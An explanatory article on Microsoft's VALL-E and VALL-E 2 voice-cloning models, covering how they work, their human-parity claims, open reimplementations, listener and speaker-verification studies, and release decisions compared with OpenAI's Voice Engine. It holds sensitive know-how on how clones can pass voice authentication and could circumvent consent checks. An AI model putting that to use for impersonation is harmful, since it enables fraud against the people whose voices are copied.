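# Microsoft's decision not to release the VALL-E 2 voice cloning model

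## The first VALL-E, January 2023

VALL-E 2 is a Microsoft model that can read text aloud in the voice of a person who was not in its training data, using a few seconds of that person's recorded speech. In June 2024, its developers reported in *VALL-E 2* that it had reached "human parity" on two standard test sets, by which they meant that it scored better than real recordings. Microsoft said on its project page, *VALL-E Family*, that it had no plans to put the model into a product or widen public access.

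Microsoft researchers had taken a similar approach with the first VALL-E, which they published in January 2023 with a warning about impersonation and without the code.

### Text-to-speech and unfamiliar voices

Text-to-speech (TTS) software turns written text into spoken audio. Most neural systems of the early 2020s did this in two stages. An acoustic model converted phonemes, the sounds that make up words, into a spectrogram, which is a chart of the sound's energy at each frequency over time. A second network, the vocoder, converted the spectrogram into a waveform. Developers trained these systems on clean studio recordings, typically dozens of hours from one speaker or a few hundred hours from many, because audio collected from the internet made the results worse.

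Such systems could sound very good with a voice from their training data, but naturalness and resemblance both dropped sharply with a new one. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced VALL-E, attributes this drop to the small amount of training data. Engineers had two main workarounds. They could train the model further on recordings of the new speaker, which meant extra work for every voice. Or they could add a speaker encoder, a network that converts a recording into a list of numbers describing the voice, though the results for unseen speakers were still disappointing. Zero-shot voice cloning removes the extra training. The software receives a short recording of the target speaker, called the speaker prompt, and must speak in that voice immediately.

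Researchers judge the results with four measures:

- Word error rate (WER) is the percentage of words that a speech recogniser gets wrong when it transcribes the audio. Lower is better.
- SIM is a score from -1 to 1 for how alike two voices are, computed by a speaker-verification model (software that checks whether two recordings come from the same person).
- SMOS is listeners' average rating, from 1 to 5, of how closely a voice matches the speaker prompt.
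- CMOS is listeners' average preference, from -3 to 3, for the naturalness of one recording over another.

Real recordings do not get perfect scores on these measures, so researchers score them too, as a baseline. In Microsoft's main test, real speech had a WER of 2.2, because the recogniser makes mistakes, and pairs of real clips from the same person had an average SIM of only 0.754. A low WER also doesn't always mean that people find the speech clear. *VoiceCraft* (2024), a paper on speech editing and voice cloning, reports that a system called FluentSpeech had a lower WER than real recordings (3.5 against 3.8), but human listeners rated its intelligibility at 3.67 out of 5, against 4.39 for the recordings. The researchers suspected that dull, slightly robotic speech is easy for a recogniser to transcribe but harder for people to understand.

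### How VALL-E works

Wang, Chen and their co-authors treated TTS as a language-modelling problem. A text model such as GPT-3 predicts the next word from the words before it, and VALL-E predicts the next piece of sound in much the same way. This requires sound to come in discrete pieces from a limited vocabulary. Raw audio is a poor fit because, at the quality VALL-E uses, it has 24,000 samples a second, and each 16-bit sample can take 65,536 possible values.

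VALL-E represents speech using codes from EnCodec, an existing neural codec. A neural codec is a network that compresses audio into discrete codes and rebuilds audio from them. EnCodec divides each second into 75 frames and describes each frame with eight codes, each chosen from a list of 1,024. Ten seconds of speech therefore become a table with 750 rows and eight columns. The first layer of codes roughly matches the frame, and each later layer corrects the error left by the layers before it. As a result, broad properties such as the speaker's identity are mostly in the early layers and fine acoustic detail in the later ones.

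Two networks fill in the table. One handles only the first column and works down it row by row, choosing each code on the basis of the text's phonemes and all the first-column codes so far. Working in sequence leaves the length of the speech open, which is useful because people talk at different speeds. The other network then fills columns two to eight in seven passes, a whole column at a time, using the columns already complete. Write x for the phonemes, P for the codes of the speaker prompt, P₁ for the first column of P, and c₁ to c₈ for the columns of the new speech. The model is then a product of eight probabilities:

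p(c₁…c₈ | x, P) = p(c₁ | x, P₁) × p(c₂ | c₁, x, P) × … × p(c₈ | c₁…c₇, x, P)

EnCodec's decoder turns the finished table back into sound.

Cloning a voice needs no special component. The user supplies three seconds of the target voice and a transcript. VALL-E receives the phonemes of that transcript followed by those of the new sentence, and it treats the codes of the recording as the opening of its own output. It then continues the sequence, and a plausible continuation of a recording is more speech in the same voice. In the researchers' samples, the echo of the room and the speaker's emotion carried over as well. When the researchers removed the prompt from the first network, WER stayed at 5.9 but SIM fell from 0.585 to 0.236, meaning that the model still spoke the right words but largely in the wrong voice.

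The first network picks its codes by weighted random sampling. The researchers had noticed that beam search, a method that hunts for the most probable sequence, could send the model into an endless loop. Sampling means that the same sentence comes out differently on each run, with different pacing or stress, and some runs come out worse than others. (This is one of the two steps that Microsoft reworked for VALL-E 2.)

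VALL-E needed far more training data than the usual few hundred hours of studio speech to work well. Microsoft trained it on LibriLight, which contains 60,000 hours of English audiobooks with about 7,000 speakers. LibriLight has no transcripts, so the team generated them with a speech recogniser it had trained on 960 hours of labelled audio, and accepted the resulting errors. Training ran on 16 Nvidia V100 graphics processors (GPUs).

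### Results against YourTTS and real speech

The researchers compared VALL-E with YourTTS, an open model they regarded as the best zero-shot system available. They tested on LibriSpeech, a set of audiobook recordings, and on VCTK, which has 108 speakers with a range of accents. VALL-E had not been trained on any of the speakers in either set. The figures below are for three-second speaker prompts. The CMOS rows give each system's naturalness relative to VALL-E, so a positive number means that listeners preferred that system.

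| Measure | YourTTS | VALL-E | Real speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, WER | 7.7 | 5.9 | 2.2 |
| LibriSpeech, SIM | 0.337 | 0.580 | 0.754 |
| LibriSpeech, SMOS | 3.45 | 4.38 | 4.5 |
| LibriSpeech, CMOS | -0.12 | 0 | +0.17 |
| VCTK, SMOS | 3.70 | 3.81 | 4.29 |
| VCTK, CMOS | -0.23 | 0 | -0.04 |

VALL-E's most impressive result was its speaker similarity on LibriSpeech, which listeners rated almost as high as that of real recordings of the same people and nearly a full point above YourTTS. Its word error rate was much weaker, at about one word in seventeen, compared with one in forty-five for real speech.

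On VCTK, listeners rated VALL-E's speech 0.04 points more natural than the real recordings. Wang and colleagues said the difference was not statistically significant, and in their introduction they described the speech as being as natural as human recordings on that set. They attributed the result to VCTK's shorter sentences and to background noise in some of the real recordings. For similarity to the speaker, VALL-E's SMOS was almost half a point below that of real speech. Its lead over YourTTS was small, although YourTTS had the advantage of having trained on 49 of the 60 speakers in the listening test. The panels were small, with twelve people rating naturalness and six rating similarity. Over all 108 speakers, lengthening the prompt from three seconds to ten raised SIM from 0.382 to 0.484.

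The researchers reported that VALL-E sometimes slurred, skipped or repeated words, because nothing in the first network forces it to go through the text in order. Even 60,000 hours of training data covered accented speakers poorly, and most of the speech was in a reading style because it came from audiobooks. The researchers expected larger models and more data to come close to solving zero-shot TTS.

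### The risk paragraph and the missing code

The paper discusses misuse in three sentences. It names two dangers, "spoofing voice identification or impersonating a specific speaker", and offers one specific remedy, that "it is possible to build a detection model" for audio from VALL-E. The researchers did not report building or testing such a model. A detector would protect only people who think to run it, and someone who answers the phone and hears a familiar voice probably would not. The researchers also said they would apply Microsoft's AI Principles, the company's general guidelines, in further development.

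The paper's demo page went further, with an ethics statement that Gain (2023) quoted in *Microsoft claims new AI can simulate voices based on three-second audio*. The researchers said they had assumed the user was the target speaker or had that speaker's approval. For wider use, they called for a detector and a protocol to secure the speaker's agreement. Microsoft repeats both conditions on its current VALL-E page, which it labels "for research demonstration only".

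Neither the risk paragraph nor the passage that Gain quoted mentions release. Microsoft published the paper and a set of audio samples but not the code or the trained model, so outsiders could not check how good VALL-E was, as SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft unveils VALL-E, a text-to-speech AI that can mimic a voice* (2023) pointed out on 10 January. AI Business' *Microsoft’s VALL-E Generates Speech From Just 3 Seconds of Audio* suggested that the absence of code "could be because" of the potential for misuse. Futurism's *Talk to Me* presented this as Microsoft's own explanation, backed by a phrase from the risk paragraph, but the paper contains no such explanation. Fear of misuse may well have been the motive, but a company can also withhold code for commercial reasons, and a lot of research code stays private for no particular reason.

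### Independent reimplementations

The paper described the design in detail and EnCodec was freely available, so other programmers could try to rebuild the model. The first attempt appeared six days after the paper, in a repository by a developer called enhuiz that Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates to 11 January 2023. The repository attracted almost 3,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, but its sample program had memorised a single utterance, and the developer described it as "not usable". The promised trained model had still not appeared in October 2024.

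Feiteng Li, an independent programmer who publishes as lifeiteng, produced a working version. Anyone could use Li's code to train VALL-E on a single GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory, but Li kept the trained models private. The project notice repeats Microsoft's sentence about spoofing and impersonation and then adds: "To avoid abuse, Well-trained models and services will not be provided." Li's notice thus explicitly links misuse to withholding, a link that Futurism attributed to Microsoft. Li also had far fewer resources than Microsoft. The demo page, lifeiteng's *VALL-E*, lists 560 hours of training speech, less than a hundredth of what Microsoft used.

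Li's restraint did not stop others from using the code to release a trained model. On 14 August 2023, about seven months after the VALL-E paper, Plachtaa (2023), a small team on GitHub, released a downloadable model of VALL-E X, Microsoft's multilingual version of VALL-E. Microsoft had published neither code nor weights for VALL-E X either, and the team credited Li's repository for the training code. Its model cloned a voice from three to ten seconds of audio, spoke English, Chinese and Japanese, and ran on a graphics card with six gigabytes of memory. It was released under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. According to Plachtaa's *Demo of reproduced VALL-E X*, the team had trained it on 1,739 hours of speech across the three languages, whereas Microsoft had used more than 80,000 hours for English and Chinese. By December, *ZMM-TTS* (2023) had used the open model as a baseline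 in its experiments.

A second trained model followed on 12 December 2023, according to the file history of Amphion's *valle_libritts* (2023). Amphion is an open-source audio toolkit from a group of Chinese universities and institutes, and its developers had trained the model on about 585 hours of English read aloud.

Li and Plachtaa posted audio samples, so the quality of the 2023 versions is hard to judge precisely. The best evidence comes from researchers who later trained the open code. *Codec Does Matter* (2024) trained an open VALL-E on LibriTTS, the same modest corpus that Li and Amphion used, and tested it on an easier task than full cloning, finishing a real utterance from its opening. WER was 7.7 and SIM was 0.41. Microsoft's VALL-E had scored 3.8 and 0.51 on a similar task. The open code did better with more data. *VoiceCraft* trained Li's version on 9,000 hours of audiobooks,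 podcasts and YouTube videos, and it reached a SIM of 0.50 on the paper's own test set. Listeners rated its resemblance to the speaker at 4.07 out of 5, against 4.44 for real speech and 3.44 for XTTS v2, a popular commercial model. Its WER of 7.1 was the worst of the five systems compared.

Expertise mattered as well as data. *VALL-E Revisited* (2024), by a small academic team, adapted the design to smaller datasets but stressed how difficult it was to implement. It also found that a model's accuracy at predicting codes was a poor guide to how well it performed.

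Results comparable to Microsoft's came only in 2024. The September 2024 version of *Amphion* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2023) reported a word error rate (WER) of 3.4 and a speaker similarity (SIM) of 0.51 on the continuation task for a new VALL-E trained on 45,000 hours of speech. These results are only roughly comparable to Microsoft's because the Amphion team tested on clips of 10 to 20 seconds, while Microsoft used clips of 4 to 10 seconds, and because the team had rebuilt the code on Llama, Meta's open language-model design, according to the notes to Amphion's *VALL-E*. Unlike Microsoft, the team posted the trained weights for anyone to download.

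## VALL-E 2 and its claim of human parity, June 2024

Microsoft researchers posted the paper *VALL-E 2* on 8 June 2024. The model keeps VALL-E's two-network design but changes how the first network picks its codes and how many it predicts at a time. These changes roughly halved the word errors, and the researchers claimed human parity after comparing the model's speech with real recordings. Their figures support the claim on LibriSpeech, though only narrowly for naturalness, but on VCTK the model does not meet their own definition of parity.

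### Repetition aware sampling

The first VALL-E's random sampling could pick any of 1,024 codes, however improbable, and improbable codes are often mistakes. Shujie Liu, one of the researchers, explained in an article for Microsoft, also titled *VALL-E 2*, that each improbable code has little chance of being picked, but ten seconds of speech take 750 draws, so some are picked.

Nucleus sampling is a common remedy. The software selects codes from most to least probable until their combined probability reaches a set limit, called top-p, and draws only from those. A low limit makes bad draws rare, but the model can then get stuck. After a stretch of silence, for example, the most likely next code may be more silence, so the model may never produce the next word.

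VALL-E 2 combines the two methods. It first draws a code by nucleus sampling and then checks how common that code has been in the recent past:

r = (times the code appears in the last K codes) / K

If r is above a threshold, the model discards the code and draws again from the full list. The researchers set K to 10 and the threshold to 0.1. If the first draw gives code 512, which already appears twice in the last ten codes, r is 0.2 and the model redraws. The second draw can give 512 again, but it can also give a different code and so break a loop. The check takes almost no time, because the redraw uses probabilities that the network has already computed. This safeguard let the researchers set top-p as low as zero, so that the model takes the most likely code unless that code has become repetitive.

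For a fair comparison, the researchers retrained the first VALL-E on the same data as VALL-E 2, 50,000 hours of transcribed English audiobooks. The retrained VALL-E has the same networks as the basic version of VALL-E 2, so the sampling rule alone accounts for the difference. The rule cut the word error rate from 3.1 to 1.5 on LibriSpeech and from 2.4 to 0.9 on VCTK with three-second prompts. The 2023 figures are not comparable because they came from a different speech recogniser. For the demonstrations on its project page, Microsoft chose sentences likely to make a model loop, including one with the word "mark" five times in a row.

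This is a large gain from a few lines of code, which the researchers printed in full. They also found that 10,000 hours of training data gave nearly the same LibriSpeech results as 50,000.

### Grouped code modeling

The first VALL-E was slow because its first network needed a separate step for every frame of sound. VALL-E 2 can predict the first-column codes of several frames in one step. Groups of two cut the 750 steps for ten seconds of speech to 375, and groups of four cut them to about 188. Write g₁, g₂ and so on for the successive groups in the first column c₁, and n for the number of groups. With x for the text and P₁ for the first column of the speaker prompt, as before, the first network's part of the model becomes:

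p(c₁ | x, P₁) = p(g₁ | x, P₁) × p(g₂ | g₁, x, P₁) × … × p(gₙ | g₁…gₙ₋₁, x, P₁)

The network predicts each code in a group without using the others, so larger groups speed up generation but make the codes less consistent with each other. On LibriSpeech, groups of two left WER at 1.5, while groups of four raised it to 2.2 and groups of eight to 4.2. Speaker similarity (SIM) fell from 0.643 without grouping to 0.566 with groups of eight.

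Grouping sometimes improved accuracy as well as speed. With ten-second prompts on VCTK, groups of two lowered WER from 3.3 to 2.3. According to the researchers, the network tends to lose its place in the text when the code sequence is very long, and grouping shortens it.

### The definition of parity and the listening tests

*VALL-E 2* defines human parity as beating real recordings on three measures. The word error rate (WER) must be lower than for real speech, the listeners' similarity rating (SMOS) must be higher, and the listeners' naturalness preference (CMOS) must be above zero. The definition leaves out SIM, the software measure of similarity, and does not require any of the differences to be statistically significant. The researchers say their conclusion comes "solely from experimental results on the LibriSpeech and VCTK datasets".

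The researchers recruited 20 native speakers of American English through crowdsourcing. For LibriSpeech, the listeners judged 40 test cases, one per speaker, with another recording of the same person as the model's prompt. For VCTK, they judged 60 cases from 60 speakers, with prompts of three, five and ten seconds. In the table of main results, WER and SIM are for a single attempt at each sentence, and the CMOS rows show preference relative to real speech.

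| Measure | Real speech | First VALL-E, retrained | VALL-E 2, no grouping | VALL-E 2, groups of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, WER | 1.6 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| LibriSpeech, SIM | 0.779 | 0.633 | 0.643 | 0.635 |
| LibriSpeech, SMOS | 4.13 | 4.45 | 4.61 | 4.51 |
| LibriSpeech, CMOS | 0 | -0.268 | +0.033 | -0.167 |
| VCTK, 3 s prompt, WER | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| VCTK, 3 s prompt, SIM | 0.623 | 0.430 | 0.447 | 0.426 |
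| VCTK, 3 s prompt, SMOS | 4.47 | 4.32 | 4.42 | 4.47 |
| VCTK, 3 s prompt, CMOS | 0 | +0.028 | +0.207 | +0.163 |
| VCTK, 10 s prompt, WER | 0.3 | 5.8 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| VCTK, 10 s prompt, SIM | 0.709 | 0.533 | 0.558 | 0.557 |
| VCTK, 10 s prompt, SMOS | 4.74 | 3.50 | 3.95 | 4.26 |
| VCTK, 10 s prompt, CMOS | 0 | +0.094 | +0.117 | +0.109 |

### Results on LibriSpeech

Without grouping, VALL-E 2 met all three conditions on LibriSpeech, but its margin on naturalness was tiny. If all 20 listeners compared all 40 pairs, a CMOS of +0.033 amounts to about 26 points over 800 comparisons, which is best read as a tie. The version with groups of two scored -0.167 and did not meet the naturalness condition. LibriSpeech was also the easier of the two tests, because its recordings come from the same volunteer audiobook project as the training data, though from different speakers.

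The lead on SMOS looks much more decisive, at 4.61 against 4.13. But the retrained first VALL-E also beat real speech on this measure, scoring 4.45, even though listeners found it clearly less natural. *Seed-TTS* (2024), a ByteDance paper, suggests why a clone can outscore the real speaker. Two recordings of one person can differ in speaking style and background sound, whereas a clone reproduces those of the prompt. SMOS therefore rewards a model for matching one particular clip, so a score above real speech does not mean that the clone captures the person's voice better than a real recording does.

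On SIM, however, VALL-E 2 scored 0.643, well below the 0.779 for real recordings. About half of the gap comes from the codec, since compressing real recordings into codes and rebuilding them lowered their SIM to 0.715. The rest comes from the model. If the definition of human parity had included SIM, VALL-E 2 would have failed to meet it on both datasets.

### Results on VCTK

VCTK is harder because its speakers have many different accents. No version of VALL-E 2 scored higher than real speech on SMOS in this dataset, at any prompt length, so none met the researchers' definition of human parity. The closest result was a tie with real speech at 4.47, using three-second prompts and groups of two. In their discussion of VCTK, the researchers describe this result as "same or better performance", a looser standard than their original definition.

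The WER comparison on VCTK depends on how many attempts the model gets. On a single attempt with a three-second prompt, VALL-E 2 without grouping had a WER of 0.9, against 0.3 for real speech. The researchers also generated five versions of each sentence and picked the one with the fewest recognition errors, provided that its SIM was above 0.3. This reduced the WER to 0.0. The procedure favors the model because it uses the same scores to select a version and to evaluate it. It also reduced the retrained first VALL-E's WER to 0.3, equal to that of real speech, so it is little help in judging what is new in VALL-E 2. Choosing among several versions is still a realistic way to use such a model, since anyone preparing a recording in advance can keep the best one.

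Longer prompts widened the similarity gap between cloned and real speech. With ten seconds of the target's voice, the best version reached an SMOS of 4.26, against 4.74 for real speech. SIM, which is calculated by software, rose with the longer prompts, but the listeners' ratings did not show the same benefit. Perhaps a longer sample gives listeners more to compare the clone with. Ratings for real recordings also rose with prompt length, which fits that explanation.

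Every system in the table, including the first VALL-E, scored higher on naturalness than the real VCTK recordings. Background noise in some of the recordings may partly explain this, as in the 2023 test.

The tests support a narrower claim than human parity. For short sentences read aloud, listeners found VALL-E 2's speech about as natural as real recordings, and it resembled a three-second clip of the speaker about as closely as the speaker's other recordings did.

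### Rival claims to be first

The researchers wrote that VALL-E 2 had reached human parity "for the first time". Another Microsoft team had made a similar claim in March 2024, when *NaturalSpeech 3* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reported the first human-level quality on LibriSpeech from a zero-shot system. The two papers share four authors, and the VALL-E 2 paper cites the earlier one. Unlike VALL-E 2, NaturalSpeech 3 generates the rhythm, content and fine detail of speech separately and takes the tone of the voice directly from the prompt.

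NaturalSpeech 3 narrowly missed human parity as VALL-E 2 defined it. It beat real speech on WER (1.81 against 1.94) and SMOS (4.01 against 3.85), but its CMOS was -0.08. The listening tests used only 12 listeners, with 20 sentences for naturalness and 10 for similarity. Its SIM almost matched that of real speech (0.67 against 0.68), whereas VALL-E 2 was far behind. VALL-E 2's claim to be first on LibriSpeech therefore rests on a difference of about a tenth of a point in naturalness, between two separate tests with different listeners. Scores for real speech vary more than that, since real LibriSpeech recordings had an SMOS of 4.5 in the first VALL-E paper, 4.13 in the second and 3.85 in the test by Ju and colleagues.

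ByteDance made a rival claim in *Seed-TTS*, published on 4 June 2024, four days before the VALL-E 2 paper. Its researchers said they had built the first zero-shot system whose speech was indistinguishable from human speech when the prompts came from everyday recordings. The system's CMOS in their English test was -0.07 on a scale from -2 to 2, and they treat anything within 0.1 of zero as no real difference. NaturalSpeech 3, Seed-TTS and VALL-E 2 on LibriSpeech would all count as equal to real speech under a similar rule.

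ByteDance's listening test was also more demanding than Microsoft's. It used expressive speech with a range of accents, dialects and emotions, and several earlier models scored below -1 on it. *Seed-TTS* lists among them NaturalSpeech 3, which had scored -0.08 on LibriSpeech. ByteDance's researchers may have had to rebuild that system, since Microsoft had released only its codec, so the comparison could be unfair. Still, the size of the drop suggests that parity on audiobook sentences may not carry over to more expressive speech. Microsoft's researchers did not report testing VALL-E 2 on such speech. The company's publication record for *VALL-E 2* lists no journal or conference, and the paper has no known public peer reviews.

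Later systems also matched or beat real speech on two of the automatic measures, word error rate (WER) and speaker similarity (SIM). *DiTAR* (2025) reports a WER of 1.69 and a SIM of 0.735 on ByteDance's English benchmark, against 2.06 and 0.73 for real recordings. Researchers have also become more careful about interpreting such scores. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) reports that lowering WER consistently made speech less natural and expressive, and that two speaker-verification models often ranked the same systems differently.

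### Can listeners recognise a cloned voice?

Listeners in Microsoft's tests rated how natural the speech sounded and how closely it resembled the speaker. They did not have to decide whether a voice was real, as someone answering the phone must. Other researchers have tested whether people can make that judgment, using clones from ElevenLabs, a company that sells voice cloning online. Their results show what voice cloning in general can do, but they did not test VALL-E 2.

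Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 American speakers and recruited 604 listeners for two experiments. In one, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking, without being told that some of the voices were artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same person" 83% of the time. The figure was 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for two different people with similar voices.

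In the other experiment, 300 listeners heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was higher for longer clips and for unscripted speech. All the listeners correctly classified six of the recordings, all of which were real and contained background noise, mouth clicks and hesitations such as "um". Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking with open-ended questions. They also note that their listeners were concentrating on the task and that people may be easier to fool in ordinary life.

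*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) used 40 speakers from VCTK, one of the two datasets in the VALL-E 2 tests. Fifty British listeners labelled the clones human 58% of the time and the real recordings 62% of the time, which was not a statistically significant difference. In a second experiment with 50 more listeners, the figures were 70% and 72%. This time a statistical measure of listeners' ability to tell the two apart was just above zero.

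The study's conditions favoured the clones. ElevenLabs received about four minutes of speech per person, far more than VALL-E 2's few seconds. The researchers also removed breaths, background noise and obvious flaws from all the clips, real and artificial, which took away some of the cues that had marked the real voices in the study by Barrington and colleagues. Lavan and colleagues found that listeners' standards shift with the other voices they hear. The same real recordings were judged human 81% of the time when played alongside less convincing synthetic voices that did not imitate anyone.

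*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) found similar results in a setting closer to telephone fraud. Participants heard 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls, and their average accuracy was below chance. They often mistook AI voices for human ones and vice versa. Many relied on pauses, hesitations and emotional tone, which current systems can imitate.

### Clones and voice-identification systems

Microsoft named spoofing voice identification as a risk, but the researchers did not report testing VALL-E 2 against a working identification system. The nearest evidence is SIM, because it comes from speaker-verification software. A typical verification system compares a new recording with a stored one and accepts the speaker if the similarity score is above a threshold.

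On this measure, the average VALL-E 2 clone was easier to tell from the target speaker than a real recording was. But VALL-E 2's clones averaged 0.643 on LibriSpeech, slightly more than the 0.623 that real VCTK speakers averaged against three-second samples of themselves. A threshold low enough to accept the average VCTK speaker would therefore also accept the average LibriSpeech clone.

Other models of the period were more of a threat. *Seed-TTS* reported average SIM scores of 0.762 for its English clones and 0.730 for real recordings of the same people, both measured against a reference recording. A system that relied on this score alone would, on average, score the clone higher than the real customer. These averages do not show how often clones would get past the voice checks at any bank or phone company. Commercial systems may use other verification models and can add checks for synthetic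 speech, which SIM does not detect.

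## The decision not to release VALL-E 2

Microsoft's researchers set out their position on release in one paragraph at the end of the introduction to *VALL-E 2*. The paragraph has eight sentences, paraphrased here in their original order:

1. VALL-E 2 is purely a research project.
2. Microsoft currently has no plans to put it into a product or "expand access to the public".
3. It could be useful in education, entertainment, journalism, accessibility, automated phone systems, translation and chatbots, among other things.
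4. How closely it matches a voice depends on the length and quality of the speaker prompt, background noise and other factors.
5. People could misuse it to spoof voice identification or impersonate a specific speaker.
6. The experiments assumed that the user had agreed to be the target speaker.
7. Real-world use with unseen speakers should include a protocol to confirm the speaker's approval and a model that detects synthesized speech.
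8. Anyone who suspects abuse can report it to Microsoft.

Microsoft published the same paragraph on the project page under the heading "Ethics Statement" and repeated its second sentence near the top of the page.

The paragraph was already in the first version of *VALL-E 2*, submitted on 8 June 2024, so the researchers did not add it in response to press coverage. The abstract of the 17 June revision links to demos that were only promised in the first version. Microsoft's own publication record for the paper dates from 17 minutes after that revision.

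### What the wording commits Microsoft to

The second sentence gives no reason, and "currently" leaves Microsoft free to change its mind. "Expand" may imply that someone already had access, but the researchers did not say who, if anyone, could use the model outside their team.

The seventh sentence is oddly phrased, because VALL-E 2 is designed to handle unseen speakers. The researchers presumably meant using it on people's voices outside an experiment. They described what that use should include, but did not promise to build either safeguard or to release the model once both existed.

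The first VALL-E paper named the same two risks, but the only specific remedy it offered was a detector. The speaker's approval was mentioned only on the demo page. The VALL-E 2 paper says real-world use "should" include both a detector and the speaker's approval. It also adds a statement that there are no plans to release the model.

Much of the rest is standard wording. Microsoft uses nearly the same ethics statement for the first VALL-E and for VALL-E R, a variant designed to keep the speech aligned with the text. Those two versions omit the first two sentences, which cover research and release. The researchers therefore did not write the passage about misuse specifically to explain why they were withholding VALL-E 2. The eighth sentence also looks like standard text, because it invites the public to report abuse of a model they cannot use.

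### "Too dangerous to release"

Many news sites treated the risks as the reason for the decision. The full headline of Live Science's July 2024 article *AI speech generator 'reaches human parity'* ended with "but it's too dangerous to release, scientists say". The article quotes no scientist saying this. It quotes only the paper and the project page. It also places the fifth sentence of the statement directly after the second, which makes the risks read like an explanation for the decision.

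Tom's Guide ran a similar headline, *Microsoft just made an AI voice generator so convincing it's too dangerous*, but its text attributed the decision only "in part" to possible misuse. PC Gamer's *Microsoft's latest speech generator is so good it's afraid to release it* based its claim on the ethics statement. In an article also titled *VALL-E 2*, the AI news site The Decoder linked the risks to the decision with "therefore", and Digital Trends did so with "As such". TechSpot was more careful and reported the lack of release plans and the risks separately.

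The Decoder also described the second safeguard as a way of digitally marking synthetic speech, but the researchers had asked for a detection model. A watermark is a hidden signal that the generating software adds to its own output, whereas a detector checks any recording for signs of synthesis, even if the developer added no watermark.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that tracks harm from AI, also recorded the coverage. Its entry, *Microsoft's VALL-E 2 AI Voice Cloning Raises Security Concerns* (2024), classes the model as a hazard rather than an incident because the coverage described possible harm but no misuse.

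The journalists' reading has some support. The sentence about having no plans is in the project page's ethics statement, which suggests that the decision wasn't purely commercial. The two conditions also imply that the researchers considered the model unready for general use without safeguards. But they never called it too dangerous to release, and having no current plans is a much weaker position than refusing on principle.

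Shujie Liu's later article for Microsoft, *VALL-E 2*, repeats the whole paragraph as a note, then describes the company's responsible-AI work in general terms, including six principles it introduced in 2018. Liu does not connect any of the principles to the decision. Concern about misuse was probably part of the reason, but Microsoft has not said how important that concern was or what other reasons there were.

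### What Microsoft published and what it withheld

Microsoft withheld the trained model but published the full method. The paper describes the two networks, the training objective for each and the sampling rule. The codec, the decoder that turns codes into sound and the training dataset all came from earlier published work. The researchers also presented ease of training as an advantage of their design. Some rival systems require the exact timing of each sound in a recording, whereas VALL-E 2 needs only recordings and transcripts, so more data is easier to collect.

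Anyone with enough computing power and expertise could therefore try to rebuild the model, as independent programmers had done with the first VALL-E. Withholding it made copying slower and more expensive, and kept a finished tool from people who lacked those resources, including fraudsters and people it might have helped. The researchers had suggested that VALL-E 2 could generate speech for people with aphasia, a language impairment usually caused by brain damage, or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively weakens the muscles.

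Microsoft's position had not changed two years later. The project page, as archived on 31 July 2026, still included both statements that Microsoft had no plans to make VALL-E 2 a product or widen access to it. gentic.news' *Microsoft Open-Sources VALL-E 2*, an AI-generated article from spring 2026, wrongly reported that Microsoft had released the code and trained weights.

### OpenAI's Voice Engine

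OpenAI had made a similar decision a few months before Microsoft. In March 2024 it previewed Voice Engine, a model that could clone a voice from a single 15-second sample. OpenAI said in its announcement, *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), that it was being cautious about a broader release "due to the potential for synthetic voice misuse". It was particularly concerned about the election year. Fortune (2024) reported that authorities in New Hampshire were investigating robocalls that had imitated President Joe Biden's voice just before the state's primary. Several start-ups were already selling voice cloning by then.

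OpenAI held back less than Microsoft did. It let the public use its Voice Engine model, but not give the model a recording of someone else. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), published the day before the VALL-E 2 paper, explained that the company had developed the model in late 2022 and was already using it in public products. The model had powered ChatGPT's voice feature since September 2023 and a text-to-speech service for developers since that November. The developers' service offered six preset voices, each based on a 15-second recording by a professional actor.

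A small group of partners had access to OpenAI's Voice Engine and had been testing custom voices since late 2023, for purposes such as translating videos in the original speaker's voice and giving non-verbal people a less robotic voice. Doctors at the Norman Prince Neurosciences Institute in Rhode Island used a video recorded for a school project to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour. OpenAI's limited access let doctors try the kind of medical use that the VALL-E 2 researchers mentioned only as a possible benefit.

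OpenAI required its partners to obtain the original speaker's explicit consent and to tell audiences that the voice was AI-generated. It did not let them build tools that let individual users create their own voices. It also watermarked the audio and monitored how partners used the model. For any broad release, OpenAI also wanted a check that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice, and a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent people.

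The company also urged banks to phase out voice-based authentication. This would reduce the first risk Microsoft named, spoofing voice identification, no matter whose model a fraudster used.

More than a year after the preview, BGR reported that Voice Engine was still available only to a short list of partners. OpenAI has since widened access to voice cloning under the name Custom Voices. OpenAI's *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced "broader access" in December 2025 but limited the feature to eligible customers. In September 2026, developers still had to ask the sales team whether they were eligible for a custom voice, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026).

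OpenAI described the procedure in its developer documentation, in a version saved on 27 October 2026. A customer uploads a voice sample of up to 60 seconds and a second recording in which the same person reads a fixed consent phrase. The system rejects the request if the speaker departs from the script or the two voices do not match. An organisation can create at most 20 voices this way. The documentation does not mention Voice Engine, so it is unclear whether the feature still uses that model.

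The consent phrase is an obstacle for someone who has only a stolen clip of the target's voice. But a fraudster could try to generate the phrase with another cloning tool, and the documentation describes no check for synthetic speech in the consent recording. How well even a strict consent procedure works may therefore depend partly on which cloning tools other developers release.

### Microsoft's commercial voice cloning

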